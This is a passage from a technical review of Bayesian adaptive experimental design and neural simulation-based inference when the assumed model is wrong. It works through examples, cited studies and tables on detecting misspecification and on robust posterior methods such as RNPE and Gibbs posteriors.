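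The true threshold is 0.6. The first tone has volume 0.5, so the person can't hear it, but they press the button by mistake. The model now rules out every threshold above 0.5. The next tones have volumes 0.25, 0.375, 0.4375 and so on. All of them are below 0.6, so the person correctly reports hearing nothing, and each report moves the estimate up towards 0.5. After ten tones the posterior lies between 0.499 and 0.5. The true threshold is outside that interval by about a hundred times its width, yet the calculated information gain is 6.9 nats, the same as if there had been no mistake.

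Nine of the ten answers were right, but they didn't help because the wrong posterior kept the later tones below 0.5, where no correct answer could contradict the mistake. Nine tones at random volumes would have had a 61% chance of including one between 0.5 and 0.6, and the person's failure to hear it would have exposed the conflict.

Under the assumed model, all 1,024 possible sequences of ten answers are equally probable, so a policy would have been trained on this history as often as on any other. The failure therefore involves no extrapolation. More generally, because the model is used both to gather and to fit the data, an adaptive method can get stuck on similar designs and produce a poor dataset, as the survey *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) describes.

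### Fitting a straight line to a curve

A wrong model can produce bad experiments even when no early mistake steers the later ones. Suppose the assumed model is y = θx for x between −1 and 1, with a standard normal prior on θ and noise with standard deviation 0.1. The truth is y = x + 0.5x², with the same noise. The expected information gain (EIG) of the first measurement is

EIG(x) = ½ log(1 + x² / 0.01)

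The EIG is zero at x = 0 and rises to 2.31 nats at both x = 1 and x = −1. The two ends still have equal EIG after any number of measurements, because in this model the outcomes don't affect the width of the posterior. A policy that always measures at 1 therefore has the same total EIG as one that alternates between 1 and −1.

| Ten measurements | Total EIG (nats) | Fitted slope | Mean squared error |
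|---|---|---|---|
| All at x = 1 | 3.45 | 1.5 | 0.133 |
| Five at each end | 3.45 | 1.0 | 0.050 |

These slopes are calculated without noise or the slight pull of the prior, and the errors are squared differences averaged over test points spread evenly from −1 to 1. The curve has height 1.5 at x = 1, so measuring only there gives the line y = 1.5x. This line differs from the curve by 0.5x − 0.5x², and the average square of that is 0.25 × (1/3 + 1/5), or 0.133. With measurements at both ends, the readings center on 1.5 and −0.5, and the best line through the origin is y = x. It differs from the curve by 0.5x², with an average square of 0.25 / 5, or 0.05.

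Measuring only at 1 also hides the problem. All ten readings are close to 1.5, so the line fits them well, and the posterior for the slope is centered at 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.03. With measurements at both ends, the line misses each group of readings by 0.5, five times the noise, which would show up in any routine check. If the model is later corrected to y = ax + bx², the readings at 1 can be used to estimate only the sum of a and b.

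Breaking the tie by alternating between the ends does not always prevent this error. Suppose the model also has an unknown intercept, y = a + θx, with a standard normal prior on a. EIG now favors alternating between the ends, and the fitted line is 0.5 + x. Its error is again 0.133, while the best possible line, with an intercept of 1/6, has an error of 0.022. The alternating design never measures in the middle, where its line is furthest from the curve. Measurements spread over the whole interval would come close to the best line, but they have lower EIG.

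Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) had already shown this in simulations in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*. Active learning bias is the extra prediction error that arises when the data a method chooses to collect are unrepresentative. Their simulations generated data from quadratic curves and fitted a straight line, a quadratic or a cubic, with 100 measurements in each of 1,000 experiments. With the quadratic and cubic models, EIG designs reached good predictions faster than random designs, and both ended at the same accuracy. With the straight line, EIG designs ended with worse predictions than random designs, and the gap was generally larger when the best line was further from the true curve.

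They found the same bias in an experiment where the outcomes do affect later choices. Simulated people accepted or rejected gambles, and the method chose each gamble from a set of 200. The model assumed that people follow expected utility theory, weighting each payoff's value by its probability. The simulated people instead followed cumulative prospect theory, in which they distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains. After 100 choices, a model trained on EIG-selected gambles predicted the answers to all 200 less well than one trained on randomly selected gambles.

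Assuming more noise reduced the bias. In the straight-line case, Sloman and colleagues raised the assumed standard deviation from 100, the correct value, to 1,000, and EIG designs then did about as well as random ones. To find out why, they kept the larger value in the model but reused the designs chosen under the smaller value. The improvement was nearly the same, so it came almost entirely from wider predictions rather than better experiments. Their error measure penalizes confident mistakes, so it favors wider predictions. In the example with ten measurements at x = 1, assuming somewhat more noise would widen the posterior but leave the estimated slope near 1.5.

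### Where the error comes from

Tang and colleagues split the prediction error of a misspecified model into three parts. Let f\* be the true function, f̄ the best approximation to it that the assumed model allows, and f̂ the function fitted to the data. With all averages taken over the test points, the mean squared error is

E[(f̂ − f\*)²] = E[(f̄ − f\*)²] + E[(f̂ − f̄)²] + 2 E[(f̄ − f\*)(f̂ − f̄)]

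The terms on the right are the misspecification bias, the estimation bias, and error amplification or de-amplification. The misspecification bias would remain even with ideal data. The estimation bias is the distance between the fitted function and the best one available, and it depends on the choice of experiments. The last term is positive if the two errors tend to have the same sign and negative if they tend to cancel.

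The last term is zero in ordinary linear regression, so an example that shows it needs a more restricted model. Suppose a theory allows only two slopes for the line through the origin, and all measurements are again at x = 1. The reading there is 1.5, so the fit selects a slope of 1.5.

| Slopes allowed | Best slope | Misspecification bias | Estimation bias | (De-)amplification | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
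| Any | 1.0 | 0.050 | 0.083 | 0 | 0.133 |
| 0.6 or 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.103 | 0.270 | −0.240 | 0.133 |
| 1.2 or 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.063 | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.133 |

When the choice is between 0.6 and 1.5, the best slope is too flat and the fitted slope is too steep, so most of the estimation bias cancels. When the choice is between 1.2 and 1.5, both slopes are too steep and the errors add up. The total is the same in every row because the fitted line is the same. Cancellation cannot bring the total below the misspecification bias, because f̄ is by definition the best function available.

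None of these terms can be computed in practice, because f\* is unknown. Tang and colleagues therefore also prove an upper bound, which sharpens an earlier one by Amortila and colleagues. With probability at least 1 − δ, the mean squared error is at most

W × ( b² + c₁ y² log(|F| / δ) / n − c₂ Â )

Here W is the largest ratio between the density of test points and the density of training points, so it grows when the experiments undersample a region that matters. b is the largest gap between f̄ and f\*, |F| is the number of functions in the model, n is the number of measurements, and y bounds the size of all outcomes and predictions. Â is the average of (f̂ − f̄)(f̄ − f\*) over the training points. The constants c₁ and c₂ are about 75 and 2 if Â is negative, and about 43 and 1.7 otherwise.

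W multiplies every term, including the misspecification, so unrepresentative experiments make a wrong model more harmful. More measurements of the same kind shrink only the middle term.

The last term has opposite signs in the exact decomposition and the bound, so a positive product increases the error, but a positive Â lowers the bound. This happens because the bound depends on how far f̂ can be from f̄, and for a given excess error, that distance is smaller when the two errors have the same sign. Tang and colleagues interpret a large Â as a sign that measuring at those points counteracts the misspecification, and they partly base R-IDeA, their rule for choosing experiments, on this idea. But the theorem shows only that a positive Â tightens the bound, not that it lowers the actual error.

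The bound's assumptions also fit adaptive experiments poorly. It requires a finite set of functions, bounded outcomes, and a fit that minimizes the training error, whereas Bayesian methods average over many functions. The training points must be independent draws from a distribution that gives every possible design a positive density. An adaptive policy breaks the independence by choosing each design based on earlier outcomes. A policy that always measures at x = 1 also makes W infinite, which makes the bound vacuous.

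Even where the bound applies, it can be very loose. Suppose 90% of the measurements are at x = 1, the other 10% are spread evenly over the interval, and the model allows a fine grid of slopes. With unlimited data the fitted slope is 1.48 and the error is 0.13, but the bound is about 6.8. Tang and colleagues acknowledge they haven't assessed how tight the bound is.

Simulations by Tang and colleagues support the general point more directly. In one, they fitted a straight line with an intercept to the curve y = 1 + 2x − 0.5x², using ten measurements. EIG designs gave larger errors than random designs, with wide variation between runs, whereas the two did about equally well with a correct quadratic model. In another, the model for locating two signal sources assumed the wrong signal strength and background level. The error under EIG rose slightly during the experiment, even though the measurements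 were becoming more representative of the test points. Tang and colleagues suspect error amplification but did not measure it.

### Testing trained policies on a changed system

These simulations used the conventional method of choosing experiments. Barlas and Salako (2025), in *Performance Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Sequential Experimental Design*, tested trained policy networks instead. They trained policies to locate two hidden sources in a plane from 30 measurements of total signal strength, then tested them on one to five sources without retraining. They trained ten policies with each training algorithm and tested each policy on 2,000 simulated experiments.

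Their baseline was REDQ, a reinforcement learning algorithm that earlier work had used for the same problem. It trains extra networks, called Q-functions, to estimate how much reward each possible design will eventually bring, and adjusts the policy to favour designs with high estimates. The reward is sPCE, the lower bound on information gain that DAD also uses.

| Sources at deployment | Random designs (nats) | REDQ (nats) | REDQ's lead |
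|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.06 | 6.28 | 1.22 |
| 2 (as in training) | 7.44 | 11.69 | 4.25 |
| 3 | 8.82 | 11.88 | 3.06 |
| 4 | 9.73 | 11.51 | 1.78 |
| 5 | 10.35 | 11.10 | 0.75 |

REDQ's lead over random designs shrinks by more than four fifths between two sources and five. This decline is hard to see in its raw scores, which were even higher with three sources than with the two it had trained on. Each extra source adds two unknown coordinates, so there is more to learn, and even random designs score twice as high with five sources as with one. Raw scores from different tasks therefore can't show whether a policy is choosing well, and the lead over random designs is a better guide.

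The mismatch may not explain all of that decline. With five sources in the same area, a random measurement is more likely to be near one of them, so careful choices may matter less. A policy trained on five sources would show how large a lead is possible, but Barlas and Salako did not train one.

The ceiling on sPCE may also make the leads over random designs look smaller than they are. Barlas and Salako used a million contrastive samples, so no experiment can score above 13.8 nats. Histories that would otherwise score higher are capped, which lowers the average of a good policy more than that of random designs. They therefore also computed an upper bound, sequential nested Monte Carlo (sNMC), which has no such ceiling because it leaves the true parameter out of the comparison group. For REDQ with five sources, this bound is 12.2 nats. Since random designs gain at least 10.35, REDQ's true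 lead there is at most about 1.8. With two sources, random designs score far below the ceiling, so their 7.4 nats is probably accurate and the lead of about 4 is real. The ceiling could therefore explain part of the decline in the lead, but not most of it.

It matters more in their other test, where the policy asks a simulated person to compare two baskets of goods on a sliding scale and tries to learn the person's preferences from ten answers. They trained the policies at a noise setting of 0.005 and tested them at 0.005 and 0.01. REDQ's lead over random designs could have shrunk a lot when the noise doubled, even though the estimated lead barely changed, from 2.64 nats to 2.65. At the training setting, the two bounds on REDQ's information gain are 13.8 and 19.9 nats, so its real lead could be anywhere from 1.7 to 8.8. At the doubled noise, it is between 2.5 and 3.7.

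Barlas and Salako also tested whether any of four alternative training algorithms makes policies more robust. DroQ adds dropout, which switches off random parts of the Q-functions during training. SUNRISE trains an ensemble, in this case of two policies. The third algorithm combines DroQ and SUNRISE, and the fourth, SBR, periodically resets the networks during training.

| Training algorithm | Lead with 2 sources | Lead with 5 sources | Lead at training noise | Lead at doubled noise |
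|---|---|---|---|---|
| REDQ | 4.25 | 0.75 | 2.64 | 2.65 |
| SBR (resets) | 3.92 | 0.91 | 2.50 | 2.55 |
| DroQ (dropout) | 4.24 | 0.74 | 2.95 | 2.99 |
| SUNRISE (ensemble) | 4.39 | 1.10 | 2.58 | 2.69 |
| SUNRISE-DroQ | 4.33 | 1.11 | 2.79 | 2.85 |

With five sources, the ensemble increased the lead by about half, but it still lost 3.3 of its original 4.4 nats. Dropout alone made no difference there. In the preference task, dropout added about 0.3 nats at both noise settings, which suggests that it improves the policy in general rather than making it more robust to the change. These gains may be slightly overstated, because Barlas and Salako used the same test results to choose settings such as the dropout rate. The combined algorithm took about 30 hours to train on the source task, compared with 13 for REDQ.

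How the ensemble is used matters more than having one. The results above come from picking one of the two policies at random for each measurement. Barlas and Salako also tried averaging the two proposed locations, as the original SUNRISE does. Averaging beat random designs by 1.3 nats with two sources, the number used in training, but did worse than random designs by 0.3 nats with three sources and 2.8 nats with five. This is probably because the two policies can propose locations near different sources, and the midpoint may be near neither.

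All these scores leave out part of the harm, because Barlas and Salako calculated them with the correct likelihood at deployment. When there are five sources, the score measures what an analyst who knows there are five would learn. An experimenter who trained a policy for two sources would presumably also fit a two-source model, and would get wrong locations even from well-chosen measurements. Hedman and colleagues likewise used the correct deployment model when they found that DAD's information gain can fall to about zero under a shifted prior. The simulations by Sloman and colleagues and by Tang and colleagues do include the effect of fitting the wrong model, since they score that model's predictions, but none of their designs came from a trained policy network.

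## Keeping the assumed model's posterior and flagging doubtful data

When the sensor sticks at 60, the assumed model's posterior is centered at 5.45, although the true value is 0. Some researchers think a network should still return 5.45, or raise an alarm if it can't, and leave the scientist to fix the model.

One argument for keeping the assumed model's posterior is that others can check it. The figure 5.45 follows from a stated prior, a stated likelihood and ten readings, so anyone with the same inputs can reproduce it. Anyone who doubts it can look to the likelihood, which makes no allowance for faults. The model would not explain an extrapolating network's figure of 2.7, even though that happens to be closer to the truth. Schmitt and colleagues argue that a trustworthy approximation of the exact posterior must be at least an intermediate goal, because parameter estimates and model comparisons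 build on it.

A faithful network also makes the model easier to fix, because any remaining error must come from the model. Suppose the scientist adds a 1% chance that a reading is a fault, with a value anywhere between −100 and 100. The exact posterior then attributes the tenth reading to a fault and moves to 0, with a standard deviation of 0.32. If the network added its own error, the scientist couldn't tell whether the change to the model had worked.

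### Testing whether real data resemble the simulations

To follow this approach, one has to notice when a dataset is unlike the training data. Schmitt and colleagues build their detector on the output of the summary network. Ordinary training lets the distribution of the summaries take any shape, so they add a second term to the NPE loss:

L = E [ −log q(θ | h(x)) ] + γ · MMD²[ h(x), N(0, I) ]

Here h is the summary network, N(0, I) is a standard normal (Gaussian) distribution with one dimension per summary, and γ sets the weight of the new term. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two distributions using a kernel k, a function that is large for two nearby points and close to zero for distant ones:

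MMD² = E[k(z, z′)] + E[k(w, w′)] − 2 E[k(z, w)]

The points z and z′ come from one distribution, and w and w′ come from the other. If the distributions are the same, points are on average as similar across the two as within each, and the result is zero. The added term therefore pushes the summaries of simulated data towards a standard normal distribution. In principle this reshapes the summaries without losing information, and in the tests the networks still inferred parameters accurately when the model was correct.

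At deployment, the test runs as follows:

1. Simulate many new datasets from the assumed model and compute their summaries.
2. Compute the summaries of the real data and their MMD from the simulated ones.
3. Repeatedly simulate as many datasets as there are real ones and compute their MMD in the same way, to learn how large it gets by chance.
4. Raise an alarm if the real MMD exceeds, say, 95% of the chance values.

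The last step fixes the rate of false alarms, here at 5%. A higher rate catches more faults.

In a model of tumor growth, the test detected almost every case in which tissue death had removed cells that the simulator predicted. For the COVID-19 model, the result depended on the number of epidemics available. The table shows how often the test flagged data from a version of the model with one part missing.

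| Missing part | One epidemic | Two | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interventions | 99.8% | 95.8% | about 100% |
| Observation process | 78.9% | 80.4% | about 100% |
| Infected carriers | 63.1% | 69.0% | about 100% |

Schmitt and colleagues then tested the real German case numbers from March and April 2020. The MMD was well below the alarm threshold, and they concluded that the model was well specified for that period. That conclusion is too strong, because the data cover only one epidemic, and with a single epidemic the test fails to detect a missing carrier group 37% of the time.

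### What the summaries leave out

A dataset can differ from the simulations even when its summaries do not. Schmitt and colleagues give an example with two readings of an unknown mean. The model assigns each reading a variance of 2, but the real variances are 1 and 3. A network with one summary learns the average of the two readings, which has a variance of 1 under both the model and the real variances, so the test cannot detect the fault. This does little harm because the estimate's stated uncertainty is still right, although giving more weight to the less noisy reading would make the estimate more precise.

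A sensor that sticks at 10 instead of 60 can do more harm. The ten readings then average 1.0. Simulated averages have a standard deviation of 1.05, so this one is ordinary, and a network that keeps only the average will not flag the data. It will also reproduce the exact posterior well, since it was trained on many similar averages. But that posterior has a mean of 0.91 and a standard deviation of 0.30, so the true value is three standard deviations from the mean. If the network also kept the variance of the readings, that variance would be 10, about 19 standard deviations above its expected value of 1.

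A network with few summaries can therefore miss model errors. Adding spare summaries helps it detect more of them but may also worsen its posteriors when they occur, as the two-dimensional normal experiment showed. Schmitt and colleagues suggest choosing the number of summaries according to whether detection or the posterior under model error matters more. For the COVID-19 model, they found that 40 combinations of its 192 summaries carried 95% of the variation, and they suggest that using only 40 summaries might make inference less fragile. Kühmichel and colleagues recommend at least two to four times as many summaries as parameters. That is a sensible default for detection and for accuracy on simulated data, but it may increase the error on real data that the model doesn't fit.

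The size of the MMD is also only a rough guide to the error in the posterior. The two rose together in the reaction-time experiment, from slow responses to mixed contamination to fast guesses, but not always in the handwriting experiment. When styles were unusually varied, the network that also received the digit's label made errors about twice as large as those of the network without it, but its MMD was 0.17, compared with 1.59 for the other network. Among the digits absent from training, 9 had the largest MMD without the label but the smallest error.

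### Why checking the fit afterwards can mislead

The more familiar posterior predictive check comes after inference and compares the real data with data simulated from the posterior. A poor match normally suggests a fault in the model, but when a network does the inference, the fault may be in its estimate of the posterior.

Suppose the sensor is working, the true value is 6, and the network's output flattens at 2.7. Datasets simulated from the network's posterior have averages around 2.7, give or take 0.44, so the real average of 6 looks impossible. The researcher might then look for a fault in the sensor model, even though that model is correct. If the network instead returned a posterior that was far too wide, with a standard deviation of 5, the simulated averages would vary so much that 6 would look normal, and the check would pass.

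The check can miss a fault even with the exact posterior. When the sensor sticks at 10, simulated datasets have averages near 0.91, close to the observed average of 1.0. The fault shows only if the researcher compares a different statistic, such as the largest reading, which is typically about 2.5 in the simulations.

Schmitt and colleagues therefore regard such checks as an indirect measure of misspecification. Their own test doesn't use the posterior, so errors in the posterior can't affect its result. Kühmichel and colleagues demonstrate the posterior predictive check on simulated validation data, where the model is correct by construction, so a poor match would indicate an error in the network.

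### Training the network to obey Bayes' theorem on real data

An alarm doesn't improve the network's answer. Mishra and colleagues try to do that by training on real data as well as simulations, even though nobody knows the true parameters behind the real data. They use a rearrangement of Bayes' theorem:

p(x) = p(θ) p(x | θ) / p(θ | x)

The left side does not contain θ, so the right side must have the same value for every θ. In the clinic, after a positive test, the right side is 0.3 × 0.9 / 0.66 = 0.41 for a bacterial infection and 0.7 × 0.2 / 0.34 = 0.41 for a viral one. If a network gave each infection a probability of 50%, the ratios would be 0.54 and 0.28. Because these differ, we can tell that the network is wrong without knowing which infection the patient has.

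Earlier work used this property, called self-consistency, to get by with fewer simulations. Mishra and colleagues turn it into a loss for a real dataset x\*:

C(x\*) = Var over θ of [ log p(θ) + log p(x\* | θ) − log q(θ | x\*) ]

The values of θ come from the network's current posterior for x\*. For the sensor stuck at 60, if the network returns 2.7, the expression in brackets rises by about 30 for each unit of θ and the loss is about 82. The loss is zero for the exact posterior, so training on it moves the network's answer from 2.7 towards 5.45.

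If the ratio equals some constant A wherever the exact posterior is positive, then q(θ | x) = p(θ) p(x | θ) / A. Since q must integrate to 1, A must equal p(x), which makes q the exact posterior. This holds for any dataset, however different it is from the simulations. In principle, adding C to the NPE loss involves no trade-off, because the exact posterior minimizes both.

Gloeckler, Deistler and Macke (2023) showed early on, in *Adversarial robustness of amortized Bayesian inference*, that tiny, targeted changes to the data can drastically alter an amortized inference network's posterior. To reduce this sensitivity, they penalize the network's Fisher information, which measures how sharply its posterior responds to the data. The penalty makes the posterior more stable but less accurate.

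In practice, the self-consistency loss can fail to detect missing parts of the posterior, because it checks the ratio only where the network already puts probability. If a network returned only the low-angle peak, with the right shape, for the ball that lands at 13 metres, the ratio would be constant across its samples and the loss would be zero. The NPE loss would penalize the missing peak on simulated throws, but may not do so for data unlike any simulation. Mishra and colleagues keep the NPE loss because training on self-consistency alone tends to be unstable.

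Their main test is the problem with ten unknown means on which standard NPE failed. They trained on 1,024 simulations and added 32 unlabeled datasets with values around 3. The posterior was then nearly exact for measurements far beyond 3, and even four unlabeled datasets clearly improved it. With 100 unknown means, the method still helped, but less. It needed unlabeled data that differed at least slightly from the simulations, so collecting more data that matched the simulations would not have helped.

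In a second test they modeled yearly changes in air passenger numbers from 15 European countries to the United States. They used the posterior from Stan as the reference. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from it, which measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.

| Parameter | NPE alone | With 4 countries | With 8 | With all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
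| Baseline change | 0.086 | 0.033 | 0.035 | 0.006 |
| Effect of previous change | 0.161 | 0.070 | 0.054 | 0.009 |
| Effect of household debt | 0.154 | 0.112 | 0.068 | 0.014 |
| Effect of GDP per person | 0.119 | 0.102 | 0.064 | 0.013 |

The network behind the impressive results in the last column had trained on every dataset used to test it. With four countries the gains were uneven. The error in the posterior mean of a fifth parameter, the logarithm of the noise level, fell only from 0.215 to 0.207. Self-consistency is thus most convincing as a way to correct the network on datasets one already has, because how well the correction carries over to new ones varies.

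The method also needs the likelihood. Without a formula for it, one can train a second network to approximate it, but the loss then measures only how well the two networks agree. If the posterior network always returned the prior and the likelihood network gave each dataset the same likelihood for every θ, the ratio would be constant even though both networks would be useless. Training on simulations rules this out for simulated data. With a learned likelihood, Mishra and colleagues still improved on NPE in the test with unknown means, but the posteriors were less accurate than with the known likelihood, especially in their width. In an image task with a learned likelihood, blurred digits came out sharper and more faithful, though the evidence is mainly visual. Computing the loss also requires evaluating q quickly and repeatedly, which makes the method impractical for diffusion models and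 some other popular network types.

Air traffic is the only one of their four case studies that uses real data. The other three change the prior and leave the likelihood correct, and in that situation the assumed model's posterior is the best target.

### Sending doubtful datasets to a slower method

If the likelihood is available, another option is to use the network for ordinary datasets and conventional sampling for the rest. *Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (Li, Vehtari and colleagues, 2024) does this in three steps.

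First, they measure the Mahalanobis distance between a dataset's summaries and the average simulated summaries, which accounts for the summaries' variances and correlations. If the distance is within the range of 95% of simulated datasets, they accept the network's posterior.

Otherwise, they take 2,000 draws from that posterior and weight each by prior times likelihood divided by q, the same ratio that self-consistency uses. The weights are all equal if the network is right, and they correct it if it is moderately wrong. The correction is unreliable when a few draws have nearly all the weight, so Li and colleagues reject the result if Pareto k̂, which describes how extreme the largest weights are, exceeds 0.7. For the sensor stuck at 60, the network's posterior is nine standard deviations from the exact one, so none of its draws would be close enough to the exact posterior for weighting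 to help.

Such a dataset goes to the third step, MCMC. The chains start from the network's draws. Although these draws had failed the earlier tests, starting from them shortened the warm-up on two of the four problems. Li and colleagues accept the result if the chains agree.

| Problem | Datasets | Network accepted | Fixed by weighting | Fixed by MCMC | Unresolved | Minutes, against MCMC for all |
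|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme values | 1,000 | 523 | 357 | 87 | 33 | 15 / 85 |
| Yes-or-no outcomes | 10,000 | 9,519 | 425 | 56 | 0 | 5 / 688 |
| Perception in mice | 8,526 | 7,213 | 1,215 | 69 | 29 | 37 / 2,217 |
| Human decisions | 15,000 | 13,498 | 827 | 554 | 121 | 659 / 11,594 |

Across all four problems, the network's own answer was accepted for 89% of the datasets. Computation took about 12 hours, including training, instead of an estimated 10 days.

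The yes-or-no datasets all came from the assumed model, so the 4.8% that failed the first test were false alarms. They did little harm, because weighting or MCMC resolved every one. The extreme-value datasets came from a prior twice as wide as the one used in training, and nearly half failed. In the real data, 15% of the mouse datasets and 10% of the human datasets failed, two to three times the false-alarm rate.

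Misses are more worrying because nothing corrects them. Li and colleagues found that some datasets close to the simulations still had poor posteriors, and stricter thresholds improved the accepted posteriors only slightly. They suggest that, where accuracy matters, every dataset should go through the weighting step, which took 0.06 to 3 seconds per accepted dataset.

### When the faithful posterior is wrong

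Computing the assumed model's posterior accurately does not correct errors in the model. Self-consistency would train the sensor network to return 5.45 instead of 2.7, which is further from the truth. The three-step workflow would flag the dataset, reject the weighted draws and run MCMC, whose chains would also agree on 5.45. The dataset would then count as resolved, although the first test had found good evidence against the model. Li and colleagues suggest revising the model if MCMC fails to converge, but MCMC can converge even when the model is wrong.

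Defenders can reply that the workflow solves a computational problem, and that the scientist should keep the original alarm and investigate it. They can add that any method that moves the answer away from 5.45 must assume something about how the model is wrong. A reading of 60 may be a fault or a rare event of real interest, and an analyst who discounts it automatically won't find out which.

This reply is persuasive when someone has the time and knowledge to repair the model. It offers little when thousands of datasets are flagged or nobody knows how to fix the simulator. Repairing the simulator also usually means training a new network. Kühmichel and colleagues are therefore less strict. They treat detection as a standard part of the analysis, but their options for dealing with a simulation gap include weighting, self-consistency, and training on deliberately corrupted simulations, which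 changes the model. They describe this last option as sometimes the simplest.

The case for keeping the assumed model's posterior is therefore strongest when the prior is wrong or there were too few simulations, because the exact posterior is then often close to the truth. Keeping it is hardest to justify when bad readings contaminate the data and an answer is due before anyone can investigate.

### Flagging a fault during an experiment

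In an adaptive experiment, the next measurement must often be chosen within seconds. Li and colleagues suggest using only the distance test in real-time work. Their MCMC step took 4 to 57 seconds per accepted dataset, which is often too long.

Some faults are impossible to flag at that point. In the hearing test, the sequence with the mistaken first answer is as probable under the model as any other, so no test of how unusual the answers are could detect the mistake.

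Whether a fault is visible also depends on the design. In the straight-line example, measuring only at x = 1 hid the curve. One reading at each end would reveal it. The model predicts that the two readings sum to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.14, but their actual sum would be about 1, seven standard deviations from the prediction. A policy that never measures where the model could fail therefore also keeps the detector from working.

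Repeated testing raises the number of false alarms. With a 5% false-alarm rate and a test after each of 30 measurements, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 79% if the tests were independent. The tests share data, so the actual chance is lower, but it is still well above 5%. The experimenter can correct for this by simulating whole experiments with the same policy, recording the largest distance in each, and using those maximum distances to set the threshold.

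An alarm can prompt the experimenter to repeat a suspicious measurement, check the equipment, or switch to evenly spread designs that don't rely on the model. It can't recover the measurements already made, and it doesn't identify what is wrong. Even computing the exact posterior with MCMC would not change the design policy. Neither Schmitt and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested their detectors while a policy was still choosing the measurements, so it is unknown how often an alarm would come early enough to save an experiment.

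## Discounting data the assumed model cannot explain

A person who saw nine readings of 0 and one of 60 would suspect the 60 and estimate θ from the other nine, rather than report 5.45. Several methods try to make a network do the same, even when nobody knows in advance what will go wrong.

Every simulator omits something. An epidemic simulator may leave out delays in reporting weekend cases, but its infection rate still describes something real, which the delays don't affect. Ward, Cannon and colleagues (2022) call such simulators "wrong but useful" in *Robust Neural Posterior Estimation and Statistical Model Criticism*. But Bayes' theorem treats every feature of the data as evidence about the parameters, including features that the simulator's builders never tried to reproduce. The argument for these methods is that if nobody can repair the simulator, it makes sense to infer the infection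 rate only from the features it gets right.

This view also suggests testing a posterior by how well it predicts a parameter that can be measured independently. *Addressing Misspecification in Simulation-based Inference through Data-driven Calibration* (Wehenkel, Gamella and colleagues, 2024) uses this test with parameters such as the position of a hatch in a wind tunnel. Even an accurate approximation of the assumed model's posterior scores poorly if it puts the hatch in the wrong place.

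### Cleaning the summaries before inference

Ward and colleagues assume that the real summaries y are a distorted version of summaries x that the simulator could have produced. The posterior is then an average over the possible clean summaries:

p(θ | y) = E over p(x | y) of [ p(θ | x) ]

Their method, robust neural posterior estimation (RNPE), computes this average in four steps:

1. Train a posterior network on simulations, as in ordinary NPE.
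2. Train a second network, q(x), to give the probability of any set of summaries under the simulator.
3. For the real summaries, use MCMC to draw many possible clean versions, each with probability proportional to p(y | x) q(x).
4. Pass every clean version through the posterior network and pool the results.

The error model p(y | x) specifies how large the distortions are likely to be. Ward and colleagues use a "spike and slab" model, after rescaling each summary to have a standard deviation of 1 in the simulations. With probability one half, the error in the real summary is normal with standard deviation 0.01 (the spike), so the summary is almost exactly right. Otherwise the error is Cauchy with scale 0.25 (the slab). Half of the slab's errors are smaller than 0.25 in size, but its tails are so heavy that very large errors remain plausible.

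Suppose the sensor network receives the mean and median of the ten readings as its summaries. The mean is 5.7 standard deviations too high, and the median is 0. In simulated data the two nearly coincide, so at least one must be wrong. An error that large in the mean is unlikely under the slab but quite possible. If the mean were right, the simulator would have to have produced an extremely rare dataset, and the median would need a large error as well. An error in the mean is millions of times more probable. With exact densities in place of the two networks, the posterior for θ is centred close to 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.4, compared with 0.30 for ten good readings.

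RNPE needs at least one summary statistic that the assumed model can explain. If the network received only the mean, and the model could not explain it, RNPE would discount the mean and return a posterior close to the prior.

RNPE is also only partly amortized. It reuses the simulations and the trained networks, but it runs MCMC again for every dataset, and Ward and colleagues used 20,000 warm-up steps and 100,000 samples. Their alternative, noisy neural posterior estimation (NNPE), adds spike-and-slab errors to the simulated summaries before training. The network then learns the posterior for distorted data directly and computes it in one forward pass. But training fixes the error model in the weights, and the network's output no longer shows which summaries look wrong.

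Ward and colleagues tested the methods on 1,000 datasets per task. The table gives the mean squared error of the posterior mean, on a scale where always guessing the prior mean would score about 1.

| Task and parameter | NPE | RNPE | NNPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal data with too much noise: mean | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Ten noisy measurements: means | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Epidemic with weekend delays: infection rate | 1.10 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
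| Epidemic with weekend delays: recovery rate | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Tumour with dead cells removed: total cells | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Tumour with dead cells removed: number of growth centres | 1.10 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Tumour with dead cells removed: cancer cells per centre | 1.92 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

In the epidemic task, weekend counts were 5% too low, and the missing cases were added to Monday's count. This small error made NPE's estimate of the infection rate worse than one that ignored the data. In one example, RNPE identified the correlation between successive days' counts as the source of the conflict and most of the other summaries as sound, which would lead a researcher to check the daily reporting.

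The gains were small for the ten noisy measurements, where the extra noise affected every summary. Even the robust methods did worse than the prior mean for the number of cancer cells per centre, probably because the distorted count of cancer cells was also a main source of information about that parameter.

When the simulator was correct, RNPE's posteriors were slightly too wide and put a little less probability on the true parameters than NPE's did. The benefit is also less certain than the epidemic result suggests. Wehenkel and colleagues later reproduced that task and found that plain NPE did best, so they doubt that the task is a meaningful test of robustness. They don't explain the disagreement, which could come from differences in how the two networks extrapolated.

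### Replacing the likelihood with a loss

A second approach changes the rule for updating beliefs. The Gibbs posterior replaces the negative log-likelihood with a loss ℓ that measures how badly each parameter value fits the data:

p(θ | x) ∝ p(θ) exp( −ω ℓ(θ; x) )

The learning rate ω sets how much weight the data get relative to the prior. If the loss ℓ is the negative log-likelihood and ω is 1, the Gibbs posterior is the ordinary Bayesian posterior. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) also uses Gibbs posteriors to choose experiments.

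The simplest change is to keep the likelihood and lower the learning rate ω, which gives a "power posterior". *Amortized Simulation-Based Inference in Generalized Bayes via Neural Posterior Estimation* (Sun, Nicholls and Lee, 2026) fully amortizes this with a network that takes the dataset and the learning rate as inputs and returns the matching power posterior in one forward pass. A user can therefore try many learning rates with almost no extra computation.

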